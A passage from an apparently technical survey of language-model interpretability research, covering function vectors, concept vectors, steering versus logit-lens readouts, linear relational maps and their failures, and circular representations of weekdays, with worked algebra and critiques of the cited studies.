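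These models are bad at the task even with examples. On images of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL was right 21.3% of the time with examples and 23.3% with the extracted vector. Each image has six objects, so guessing among the other five would score 20%. Fu and colleagues then trained the vector on 1,000 images without examples, keeping the model's weights fixed, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. OpenFlamingo improved only from 11% to 13.6%. Qwen3-VL can therefore locate objects by relation when given the right vector, but the examples don't produce one. The trained vector steers the model better than the extracted one but is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

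They also combined vectors for relations that had no vector of their own, such as "above left". They used one solved example, with objects x₁ and y₁, to set the weight of each basic relation:

weight of v = P(y₁ | x₁, v) / sum of the same probability over all four vectors

The weighted sum raised accuracy on new images from 28.7% (with four examples in the prompt) to 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, and from 8.1% to 16.8% in OpenFlamingo.

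### What one vector cannot make a model do

A function vector mostly triggers abilities the model already has. The text experiments use simple tasks and score only the first token of the answer. Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of when one vector is too few. They conjecture that it acts as a single worked example, made by blending the original ones. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which learns from pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) generated by a matrix. One attention layer of such a model estimates that matrix as

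M ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

When the prompt has an arrow between x and y, the model learns in training to store a weighted blend of the examples, (x̄, ȳ), at the arrow. Moving this blend into a prompt without examples makes it the only example there, so the matrix M that the model applies to the input is proportional to ȳx̄ᵀ. M has rank one and therefore sends every input to a multiple of ȳ.

A rank-one matrix M can't swap two vectors x and y unless y = x or y = −x. If Mx = y and My = x, then x and y are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = My = cMx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that a single vector would fail on tasks that mix a relation with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b". They tested this in Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt.

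| Task | Forward: examples | Forward: vector | Inverse: examples | Inverse: vector | Mixed: examples | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase ↔ uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Verb ↔ "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| English ↔ Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
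| Antonyms | | | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |

On letters, the vector produced the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. The vector does work on antonyms, an exception that Dong and colleagues explain by treating them as the case y = −x. It also works on copying, where y = x (0.98).

The failure does occur, but the theory can't be literally true of language models. If every output were a multiple of ȳ, the model could give only two top answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Real function vectors produce dozens of different capitals, because later layers supply facts that are in neither the vector nor the examples. The failure may instead occur because the model handles uppercasing and lowercasing as separate tasks, and the letter in the question determines which one is right. A vector extracted with an unrelated letter can't specify which task to use. Antonyms don't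 have this problem, because the relation is the same in both directions.

If the theory is right, several vectors should work better than one. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B prompts with a few examples and replaced the state at every arrow with its own vector, instead of replacing only the state at the last arrow. With four examples, accuracy on mixed tasks was 67.2% without any vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. The extra vectors added only about two points, so they solve little of the problem. For a relation that has to run in both directions, it is safer to extract a separate vector for each direction and choose between them before running the model.

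## Checking function vectors across prompt formats and layers

A function vector that makes a model name capitals may represent more than the relation "capital of". It comes from the last token of prompts in one format, where the model is also preparing a particular type of answer, such as an English word or the letter of a multiple-choice option. If the vector encodes both the relation and the answer type, it may steer the model well on prompts in that format and badly on others.

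### Open questions and multiple choice

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same relation from open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They used seven relations (antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals) and four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B). They chose the attention heads much as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged each head's effect over all three formats.

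In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same question format. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. The antonym vector from open questions is therefore closer to the plural vector from open questions than to the antonym vector from multiple choice. The use of answer letters in multiple choice doesn't explain this, because the vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word.

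Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". The cosines alone don't establish that. Suppose each vector is the sum f + r of a format vector f of length 3 and a relation vector r of length 1, with all of these at right angles to one another. Then

same format, different relations: cosine = 9/10 = 0.9

same relation, different formats: cosine = 1/10 = 0.1

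This matches the reported pattern, although both antonym vectors contain exactly the same r. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would reveal it.

A patching experiment suggests that the formats share something. The researchers inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. With outputs from multiple-choice prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by 23 percentage points on average. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points.

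### Concept vectors

The researchers then searched for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they did the following:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts.
2. Give each pair a 1 if the two prompts share a relation and a 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and these labels.

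The sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations is called a concept vector. These heads are mostly different from the function-vector heads. In each of the four models, the top five of each kind have no heads in common and the top 20 share between zero and four, although both kinds are in similar layers.

Concept vectors group by relation across formats, partly because the researchers chose the heads for that property. Steering is a more independent test. Each test prompt contained three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, and then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the word. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that fits that relation.

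For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
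| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encodes the antonym relation but also pushes the model to answer in French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly makes the model open a bracket, as it would before an option's letter. Vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, so the push towards French may be a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

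This example probably shows concept vectors at their best, because the researchers tuned the number of heads and the steering strength on antonym prompts. They also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which amplifies any format information in them, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs unscaled. Across all the relations, function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, while concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains.

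Concept vectors do little in a prompt without examples, and patching in the outputs of their heads doesn't restore the right answer in corrupted prompts. They seem able to strengthen a relation the prompt already demonstrates but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads may be a redundant backup, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

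The important heads also change when a prompt states the task instead of demonstrating it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The 20 strongest heads for instructions and the 20 strongest for examples had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector.

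### Rewording the question

Nadaf found that function vectors transferred much better when only the wording of the prompt changed. The study covers 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =" and "What is the capital of {X}?". Extracting a vector from one template and testing it on another gives 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

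In the base version of Llama, antonym vectors scored 74% both on the template they came from and on the others. On other templates, the score for capitals fell from 67% to 63%, and the score for translation into Spanish fell from 83% to 66%. Switching from a sentence to a question or to code-like notation made no detectable difference in any model. Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer.

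These results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues, because rewording a question is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice. All of Nadaf's templates prompt the model to continue with the answer itself. Opiełka and colleagues also found very similar vectors within a single type of question.

Good transfer between wordings doesn't prove that the vector encodes the relation. Nadaf computes the vector as the average state after five examples minus the average state for the same questions without examples. Both sets of prompts name the relation, so the subtraction may cancel some of the information about it. What remains could be largely an instruction to answer right away with a single word, which would work in any wording. The base Llama model named 84% of capitals with five examples and 8% with none, so it had evidently stored many capitals that it didn't output without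 examples. One could test this explanation by adding the antonym vector to questions about capitals. If the model then names more capitals, the vector isn't specific to antonyms.

### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf also tested whether the logit lens can recover the answer in cases where steering works. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts with no examples and no added vector. An answer counted as readable if, at some layer, the lens ranked its first token in the top ten for more than 10% of the inputs. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The table covers all 72 combinations of task and model.

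| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer at some layer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens finds it at no layer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was for capitals in the base Llama model. Adding the vector after layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best template, but the lens decoded the capital for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. Nadaf infers that function vectors steer the model through pathways that its unembedding can't decode.

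That doesn't follow, because the lens readings come from runs without the vector. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's own prediction, so a low reading there means the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model gave the right answer less than 10% of the time. The other three concern the first letter of a word, where the scoring accepts the letter anywhere in the first three tokens, so it is easy to match by chance.

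In the toy network from the discussion of function vectors, the lens can fail to find an answer because the network hasn't computed it, rather than because the answer is hidden. The later layer raises the score of "Paris" only when the subject is France and the task is to name a capital, so no layer raises it in a run that doesn't set the task. Adding a vector that sets the task makes the later layer compute "Paris", and the lens can read it from that layer on.

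Nadaf's second experiment applied the lens to steered runs and found this pattern in the instruction-tuned Mistral. When the task was to name an object's colour, the share of answers the lens could read rose from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, however, the share for capitals stayed below 8% at every layer after the vector was added. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma work differently, perhaps by redirecting attention.

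A difference in scoring is a simpler explanation. If a steered model is about to write "Paris", the lens must rank it highly at the last layer. But the steering score counts the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens score tracks only one particular first token. That token may be the wrong one, because tokenizers treat "Paris" with and without a leading space as different tokens. Checking which token each steered model generates would show whether this is the cause.

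Nonlinear decoders that Nadaf trained on the unsteered states found the missing answer in five of the ten cases, including the Llama capitals. For those, the right capital was in the top ten for 40% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the control decoder. This result also needs checking, because a decoder trained from scratch has no examples of a capital that occurs only in the test set, though several capitals may share a first token.

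Three of the five cases that no decoder could read are about colours. We can conclude little from those three, because the control decoders for colours scored too high for a real decoder to beat.

### Reading directions and steering directions

Nadaf presents these results as evidence that the linear representation hypothesis combines two separate claims: that a linear readout can find a feature, and that adding a vector can change it. The two claims do need separate tests, but Nadaf used the lens to look for "Paris", while the function vector presumably represents something like "name the capital". Because these are different features, the results don't show that a single feature can be changed by adding a vector but not found by a linear readout.

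Park and colleagues define both directions for a single concept, such as the change from English to French. Their reading direction g comes from differences between unembedding vectors, such as "roi" minus "king". If the next word must be one of the two, the log-odds of the French one are proportional to h·g, where h is the final hidden state. Their steering direction d raises the probability of French and leaves unrelated concepts, such as male or female, unchanged. This requires

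d·g > 0 for its own concept, and d·g = 0 for every concept that can vary independently of it.

In two dimensions, suppose the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to a state raises both readings by 1. To raise the gender reading by 1 and leave the language reading unchanged, the steering direction has to be (1, −1). The corresponding steering direction for language is (0, 1). The reading and steering directions for gender have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although the first reads gender exactly and the second changes only the gender reading.

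Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one matrix M turns every reading direction g into its steering direction d = Mg. In this example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For a real model, they estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, extend this idea by recomputing the covariance at each small steering step, weighting every word by its current probability. In Gemma-3-4B, adding a reading direction for third-person verbs directly to the state also moved probability to unrelated words such as "to". The corrected steps moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". They applied the method only to the final hidden state and left the middle layers to future work.

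Function vectors enter the network at those earlier layers, so neither theory specifies which reading direction should go with them. A function vector is also a displacement, because it is an average of head outputs or a difference between average states. There is no reason to expect the unembedding to give sensible words when applied to it, and for most of Nadaf's vectors it didn't, even when steering was more than 90% accurate.

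A single vector can still both detect a concept and steer a model towards it. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, by subtracting the average internal states for stories about one concept from those for stories about the other. These vectors found examples of their concepts in real conversations and web text, and steered the models' answers towards those concepts. The vectors also barely changed with the prompt around each story, with average cosine similarities of 0.92–0.97 between five formats.

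Two differences from function vectors may explain this stability. The average is taken over the tokens of a whole story instead of the single position before an answer. Both kinds of story also have the same format, so the subtraction removes whatever the format adds. It is easy to do the same for relations by subtracting the average vector of several relations in the same format.

A fairer test of function vectors would try to decode the relation from the hidden states instead of the answer. One could train a linear decoder on open questions to tell "antonym" from "capital" at the layer where the vector is added, then test it on multiple-choice questions. If adding the antonym vector changes the decoder's output to "antonym" in both formats, the same feature can be both read and steered at that layer. If the model gives antonyms but the decoder's output doesn't change, that would be the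 dissociation Nadaf describes, at least for linear decoders.

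## Telling which relations a linear map will miss

On many of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested, the estimated map often gives a different answer from GPT-J, although GPT-J gets every fact in the test right. GPT-J may compute these relations with something more complicated than an affine map, or the researchers may have estimated or scored the map badly.

We can predict some failures with algebra. No added vector can represent a symmetric relation or a cycle, but a matrix can represent both. The relations that a matrix also seems to miss are harder to predict.

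### The relations that fail in GPT-J

The table shows the number of different objects for some of the relations, with the two scores for their maps in GPT-J.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Pokémon → its evolved form | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
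| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Adjective → superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For chief executives, the 6% ceiling held at every layer and for every choice of examples. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations linear maps approximate worst tend to have the names of people or companies as answers. They tentatively suggest that these sets of names are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it uses a more complicated method that may involve several layers.

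The size of the answer set explains only part of the pattern. The four relations with more than 100 objects all score below 0.25, but the ten with 44 to 100 objects range from 0.15 to 0.98. Superlatives and past tenses may be easier because the answer resembles the subject ("fast", "fastest"), so the map can keep much of the original word, whereas a company's name doesn't indicate who runs it. Other differences must matter too, because the map for capitals works well even though a country's name rarely indicates its capital.

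### Ruling out other causes of a low score

The first thing to check is the layer, because the layers that Hernandez and colleagues chose for editing are often too early for reading. Repeating the faithfulness test at every layer on held-out subjects would show whether a later layer works better.

The splitting of names into several tokens is a less likely cause, because the test is usually easier when answers share a first token, as many fathers' names do. But a rare name can begin with an uninformative fragment, which might lower the score. One can check this by averaging the object's state over all the tokens of its name when estimating the map, as Chanin and colleagues did, and then ranking whole names.

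The estimate itself may be bad, as the Jacobian map was for the tense of sentences. The check is to fit the map in a second way. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in W. They fitted it to three quarters of the subjects for each relation and scored it on the rest:

Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

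The score measures how much closer in direction the map brings the subject's state to the object's. The chief executive relation scored 0.62 and the father relation 0.69, compared with 0.94 for landmarks and their countries, so the first two relations look hard for both estimators. The constellation and product-maker relations each scored 0.92, even though their Jacobian maps did poorly in GPT-J. For those two relations, the problem may be the Jacobian estimate or the older model.

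A high Δcos doesn't prove that the map finds the right object. If the states for all constellations point in similar directions, a map that always returns their average also scores well. Lu and colleagues found that Δcos correlates strongly with faithfulness across 28 relations (0.86 to 0.90), but an individual relation's score still needs to be compared with the score of a constant answer.

The state may also not contain the fact. Replacing one company's whole state with another's tests this. If the model doesn't then name the second company's chief executive, the fact comes from somewhere else, and no decoder applied to that state alone can reproduce the model's answers.

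If a relation passes all these checks and the map still fails, nonlinearity becomes the best explanation. Hernandez and colleagues didn't test a nonlinear decoder, and GPT-J names too few chief executives correctly to train one well. Their conclusion that the model decodes chief executives nonlinearly is plausible, but it rests on the failure of the linear methods they tried.

### What models do with invented subjects

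Linearity also predicts how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters about these subjects. The right response was to decline. The models made up answers more often for relations with a high Δcos, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed the nonexistent landmark "Tedoso Hall" in the United States.

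A relation with a shared linear structure may let the model produce a plausible object for any subject, including one it has never seen. On real subjects, wrong answers for the more linear relations were also more often of the right type, such as an incorrect country when the answer should be a country. For less linear relations, models tended to invent people who don't exist.

A simpler explanation is that relations with a few common answers are easy both to fit and to guess. Lu and colleagues controlled for the spread of possible answers and still found the link, but they acknowledge that the controls don't fully separate the two explanations. The link could still provide an easy warning sign, since a linear map is less likely to work for a relation if the model mostly declines to answer when asked about invented subjects.

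### Relations with several right answers

India has both Hindi and English as official languages, and many other countries have English too. Relations like this are many-to-many, and they did badly in a test by Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R such that

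Ls + Ro = 0 exactly when s and o are related.

The map o = Ws is the special case of Ls + Ro = 0 in which L is W and R is minus the identity. Real relations rarely fit exactly, so the researchers look for matrices that minimize the error, which is the average squared length of Ls + Ro over related pairs. They also require the squared length to be at least 1 for every unrelated pair, because otherwise setting both matrices to zero would give zero error.

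The study extended the 40 relations in BATS from 50 to 100 word pairs each and treated all other combinations of a first and a second word as unrelated. It used vectors from GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT.

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation (such as adding a suffix) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
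| World knowledge | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meaning | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The error for parts and wholes, a many-to-many relation, was above 1 in all three models. For binary antonyms, where fewer words have several partners, it was about 0.33. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that models encode word forms almost perfectly linearly but have more trouble with many-to-many relations.

However, much of this follows from the definition and would hold for any vectors. Write (s, o) for the vector made by joining s and o end to end. Then

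(Britain, Hindi) = (Britain, English) − (India, English) + (India, Hindi)

The Indian terms cancel in the first half and the English terms in the second. If L and R give zero for the three related pairs on the right, they must also give zero for Britain and Hindi, which are unrelated. Whatever the embeddings, the error is therefore above zero for any relation in which A goes with x and y, and B goes with x but not y.

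The same equation gives a minimum error. The result for Britain and Hindi must have a length of at least 1, so the lengths for the three related pairs must add up to at least 1, and their squares must average at least 1/9. The reported errors are higher, partly because each word can be in many such groups. The method also searches only some of the possible matrices, so its errors may be larger than necessary.

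The zero errors for word forms are no more informative. A pair of GloVe vectors has 600 numbers, and the derivational relations have between 101 and 202 related pairs, which leaves at least 398 directions orthogonal to every related pair. If L and R use only those directions, their output is zero for all related pairs. When the pairs are one-to-one, an unrelated combination of random vectors will almost certainly have some component in those directions, and scaling up the matrices makes the output for that combination as long as required. So random vectors would also give zero error. The method assigns random vectors to words that are missing from GloVe's vocabulary.

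A useful control is to shuffle the second words among the pairs and repeat the calculation. If the error is still zero, the original result is not evidence about the relation. Testing the matrices on new word pairs would be another useful check. The maps that matched GPT-J on 95% of held-out pairs are better evidence that word-form relations are linear.

The affine maps that Hernandez and colleagues use avoid the problem with many-to-many relations. The unembedding scores each word separately, so a map can favour several right answers at once. Suppose the map's output is (1, 1) for India and (1, −1) for Britain, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "English" and (0, 1) for "Hindi". For India, both languages then score 1, while for Britain, English scores 1 and Hindi scores −1.

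A linear map can't list the answers when a relation has several. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied cases where Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct correctly named three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention copies the subject to the last token, and the feedforward layers then raise the scores of all three answers, including any already given. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and the feedforward layers strengthen this effect.

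A map that takes only the subject as input could reproduce the first step, but it would always return the same top answer for a given subject. Hernandez and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only the object that GPT-J predicts. They suggest that later work could compare the map's whole distribution over possible answers with the model's.

### Hierarchies

Osaka is part of Japan, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is part of Asia. The relation is "part of" at each step, but one map may not work for all of them. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated a separate Jacobian map for each step and each subject area. They inverted the maps, as Chanin and colleagues did, to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They then tested the maps on held-out branches. For locations,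 they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on facts the model knew. The baseline, a linear classifier (SVM), had an advantage because its training included part of the test data. An edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

| Area | Right parent, map | Right parent, SVM | Edit succeeds, map | Edit succeeds, SVM |
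|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

These relations have many subjects for each object, so having many subjects per object isn't enough on its own to make a linear map fail. Editing worked less well in the larger Qwen3 14B, with a success rate of 12% for both organisms and research topics. The maps in that model still identified the right parent for 80% of organisms.

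Changing the subject area matters more. When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map from one area and applied it to another, it often still identified the right parent, but edits succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of areas. The matrices for different areas also depend on different directions of the subject's state. A map that scores well in one area may therefore fail in another, especially for editing.

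Sakata and colleagues also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every area. They compared the clouds of points that the directions form and found an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. But they passed the hierarchical vectors through an inverted map and averaged them, while the noun vectors came straight from the model. Some of the difference may come from that processing, and putting the nouns through the same steps would show how much.

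### How often a fact occurs in the training data

In their 2025 paper on pretraining data, Merullo and colleagues tested whether maps work better for facts that a model has seen more often. They used two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public, and searched about 2 trillion tokens for the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations. They counted a subject and object as co-occurring when both appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used an existing index of its training data. They preferred the causality score to faithfulness because a partly trained model that gives the same word for nearly every subject can still score high on faithfulness.

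Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences. Its correlations with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) occurred on their own were lower. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Smaller models may need more exposure, but three models are too few to establish this.

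The threshold didn't depend on how far training had progressed. Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo at eight points, starting at 41 billion tokens, and relations that had passed the threshold by then had good maps. Some relations below the threshold had good maps too, so a map is still worth testing when the count is low.

Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt includes examples, but edits made with the map succeed only 44% of the time, so the model clearly encodes many of these facts in a form that the map doesn't capture well. Chief executives and their companies also co-occur rarely, and the map for that relation is poor. The reverse was true of foods and their countries at one point in training, when edits succeeded 65% of the time but the model's accuracy was only 42%.

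The relationship is strong enough to use in reverse. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a word occurs in the training data from how well a relation's map works. For relations left out of its training, it estimated the object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When they trained it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, it did so 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the language model's accuracy and the probabilities that model gives to the right answers. Individual estimates can be far off. For "Princess Diana", which occurs 27,094 times, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Estimates of how often a subject and object occur together were little better than always guessing the average.

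This evidence doesn't prove that repetition makes a relation linear. Countries and capitals also appear in more varied texts than companies and executives do, and a country's capital rarely changes. Two names can also appear together in text that doesn't state the fact, as Paris and France do. For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their colours, the correlation was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues say they can't make a causal claim because that would require training models on altered data, which costs too much. A smaller experiment could add invented facts to a model's training data, repeat some far more often than others, and compare the maps.

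### Why training favours linear structure

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain linear structure with a simplified model of language in which each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

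If f is the final hidden state and g is a word's unembedding vector, the softmax gives

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = f·(g_king − g_queen)

Suppose sex is independent of the other concepts, so that the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves sex open. The same value then applies to "man" and "woman", so

f·(g_king − g_queen) = f·(g_man − g_woman)

for every such context. The two differences can therefore differ only in directions that none of these states use. Everywhere else, they are the same vector.

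Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument for contexts that determine the sex. In "The king's wife is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening g_king − g_queen in whichever direction best separates male contexts from female ones. That direction depends on the contexts, not the word pair, so the difference between "man" and "woman" turns toward it too.

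The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with related differences between words, as the theory predicts, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

The theory explains parallel differences between words but doesn't derive an affine map from a musician to an instrument. It also doesn't predict which relations will fail. Telling 287 chief executives apart would take many yes-or-no concepts, and learning each concept requires contexts in which it varies. This might be one reason rare relations do worse, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it.

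Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study whether different models should agree on which relations are linear. Let f(s) be the final state after a text s, and f(sq) the final state after s followed by a question q. The relation is linear if

f(sq) = A f(s) + a, with the same A and a for every s.

Now take a second model with exactly the same next-token probabilities and final states f′. If the two models' vectors have the same length and make use of every dimension, then f = M f′ for some invertible matrix M. Substituting this into the equation gives

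f′(sq) = (M⁻¹AM) f′(s) + M⁻¹a

The relation is therefore linear in the second model too. More generally, Marconato and colleagues prove that equivalent models share the property as long as it concerns only the part of the state that affects the output. Whether a relation is linear in this sense then depends on the probabilities a model has learned, not on how it arranges its vectors.

This may help explain why maps tend to work for the same relations in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. But the theorem applies only to models that produce identical probabilities, and these three don't. Like the proof by Park and colleagues, it also covers only the final layer.

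The guarantee is weaker for parallel differences between words. Two equivalent models need to agree only on the part of each vector that affects the output, so the rest could be distorted enough to hide the parallels. Still, researchers keep finding parallels in plots of whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the vectors in real models may happen to use every dimension, or that the training algorithm or the architecture favours models with small distortions. They leave open which explanation is right and why linear relations arise.

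## Handling cyclic relations such as weekdays and months

If a day has the same vector as a subject and as an answer, no added vector can represent "the next day". Adding it seven times to Monday would have to give Monday again, so the added vector would have to be zero, and it could not turn Monday into Tuesday. The same holds for "the next month" after twelve additions.

### Seven points on a circle

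A matrix has no such difficulty. Suppose the states for the days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, 51.4 degrees apart.

| Day | State | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
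| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

Each step from one day to the next has length 0.87, but the seven steps point in different directions and add up to zero. A translation estimated from the whole week is therefore zero and predicts that each day follows itself. Estimating it from six days is worse, because without Monday's step the average is (0.06, −0.13), which moves Monday slightly towards Sunday.

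A turn of 51.4 degrees gets every day right:

new x = 0.62x − 0.78y

new y = 0.78x + 0.62y

A rotation that takes each day to the next is multiplication by a matrix, which is an affine map with b = 0. Cycles are therefore compatible with affine maps, but they are evidence against translations and one-dimensional features. If a single number x encoded the day, an affine map would have the form wx + c, and seven applications would multiply the difference between any two days by w⁷. Seven steps return each day to itself, so w⁷ = 1 and therefore w = 1. The map is then a translation, which returns to its starting point only if c = 0, when it doesn't move at all.

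In a real model, a day may have one vector as a subject, s, and another as an answer, o. If s comes from a middle layer and o from the last layer, the circle of days may have rotated by exactly one day between the two layers, and a translation could then produce the next day by coincidence. A translation couldn't also work for "two days later", because both relations would need the same vector, the difference between the centres of the two circles.

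### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in real models. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of dictionary vectors in use)

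The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, E computes how strongly x activates each one, and ReLU sets negative activations to zero. For Mistral 7B, whose states have 4,096 numbers, the dictionary had 65,536 vectors.

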